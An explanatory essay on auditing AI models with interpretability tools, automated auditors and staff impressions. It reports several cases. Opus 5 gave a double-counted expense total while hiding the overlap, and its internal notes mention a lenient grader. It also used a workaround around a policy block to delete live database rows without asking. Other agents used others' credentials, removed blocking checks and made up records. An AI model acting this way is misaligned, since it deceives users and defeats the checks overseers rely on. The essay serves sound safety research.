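Interpretability tools can sometimes show what a transcript leaves out. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the model's internal activity at each point in a transcript into a short text description. An AI investigator read these descriptions and looked for conflicts with the model's stated reasoning.

In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and identified two rules that would count the same receipt twice. Its written reasoning included a plan to include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

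In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows of a live database, and the model used a workaround instead of asking the user. The tool's output suggested that the model believed, wrongly, that the user had already approved the deletion. Someone reading only the transcript could not tell whether the model had made this mistake or had deliberately ignored the user, and a developer would respond differently to each.

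The descriptions could be wrong, since they come from a trained component whose workings are hard to check. Anthropic also ran the tool mainly on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, and mostly on an early version of Opus 5. It would have to run the tool on randomly chosen transcripts as well to find out how often something similar lies behind an innocent-looking answer.

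### Will better tools make staff impressions unnecessary?

Automated auditing can find flaws that nobody specifically suspected. One of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency that Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

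Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. The company didn't need an employee to suspect these behaviors first.

Staff also can't read as much as such tools can process. Anthropic used Claude to summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training, and found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 gave a confident answer that its own reasoning did not support. Anthropic says models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

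But someone still has to decide what an automated audit should look for. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 used about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. If a flaw appears in only one kind of situation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,600 situations would have about a 15% chance of including that kind. The real chance might be higher, because the auditor explores variations on each scenario, but an employee who has seen the flaw could write a suitable scenario the same day.

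A test can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. During the internal trial of Opus 5, staff complained that the model made confident, unsupported claims and then retracted them theatrically. Yet it scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's test of overconfidence, better than any earlier model. That test checks whether a model reads the documentation of an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command that might change something, so a model can pass it and still make confident, unsupported claims about other things.

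Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a draft of Opus 5's alignment assessment with the company's private discussions. Mythos 5 reported that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and that it left out internal reports of Opus 5 passing on other agents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic then revised the draft and said it planned to add tests with several agents and new measures of overconfidence.

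Staff impressions can mislead too. Anthropic said some of the feedback on Opus 5 didn't match the trends it found when it tried to measure the same behaviour. None of the themes in the feedback was entirely new, as one would expect from people using the model for ordinary work.

The evidence suggests that a detailed inspection is unlikely to find a flaw unless there is already some reason to suspect it. That reason can come from a broad automated search instead of an employee, and probably will more often as models become better at writing scenarios and judging the results. Staff are most useful where such a search is weakest, for instance on long projects, with unusual combinations of tools, or when a fault has no name yet.

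Researchers could use AuditBench to test how much vague impressions help auditors. People would use one of its models for an hour and write down anything that felt odd, and half of the automated auditors would receive these notes. A remark such as "it gets too cheerful if you keep talking to it" might have stopped the auditor from mistaking growing cheerfulness for sycophancy. If the notes also helped with the hardest models, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points, a developer would have good reason to keep collecting impressions no matter how good its tools became.
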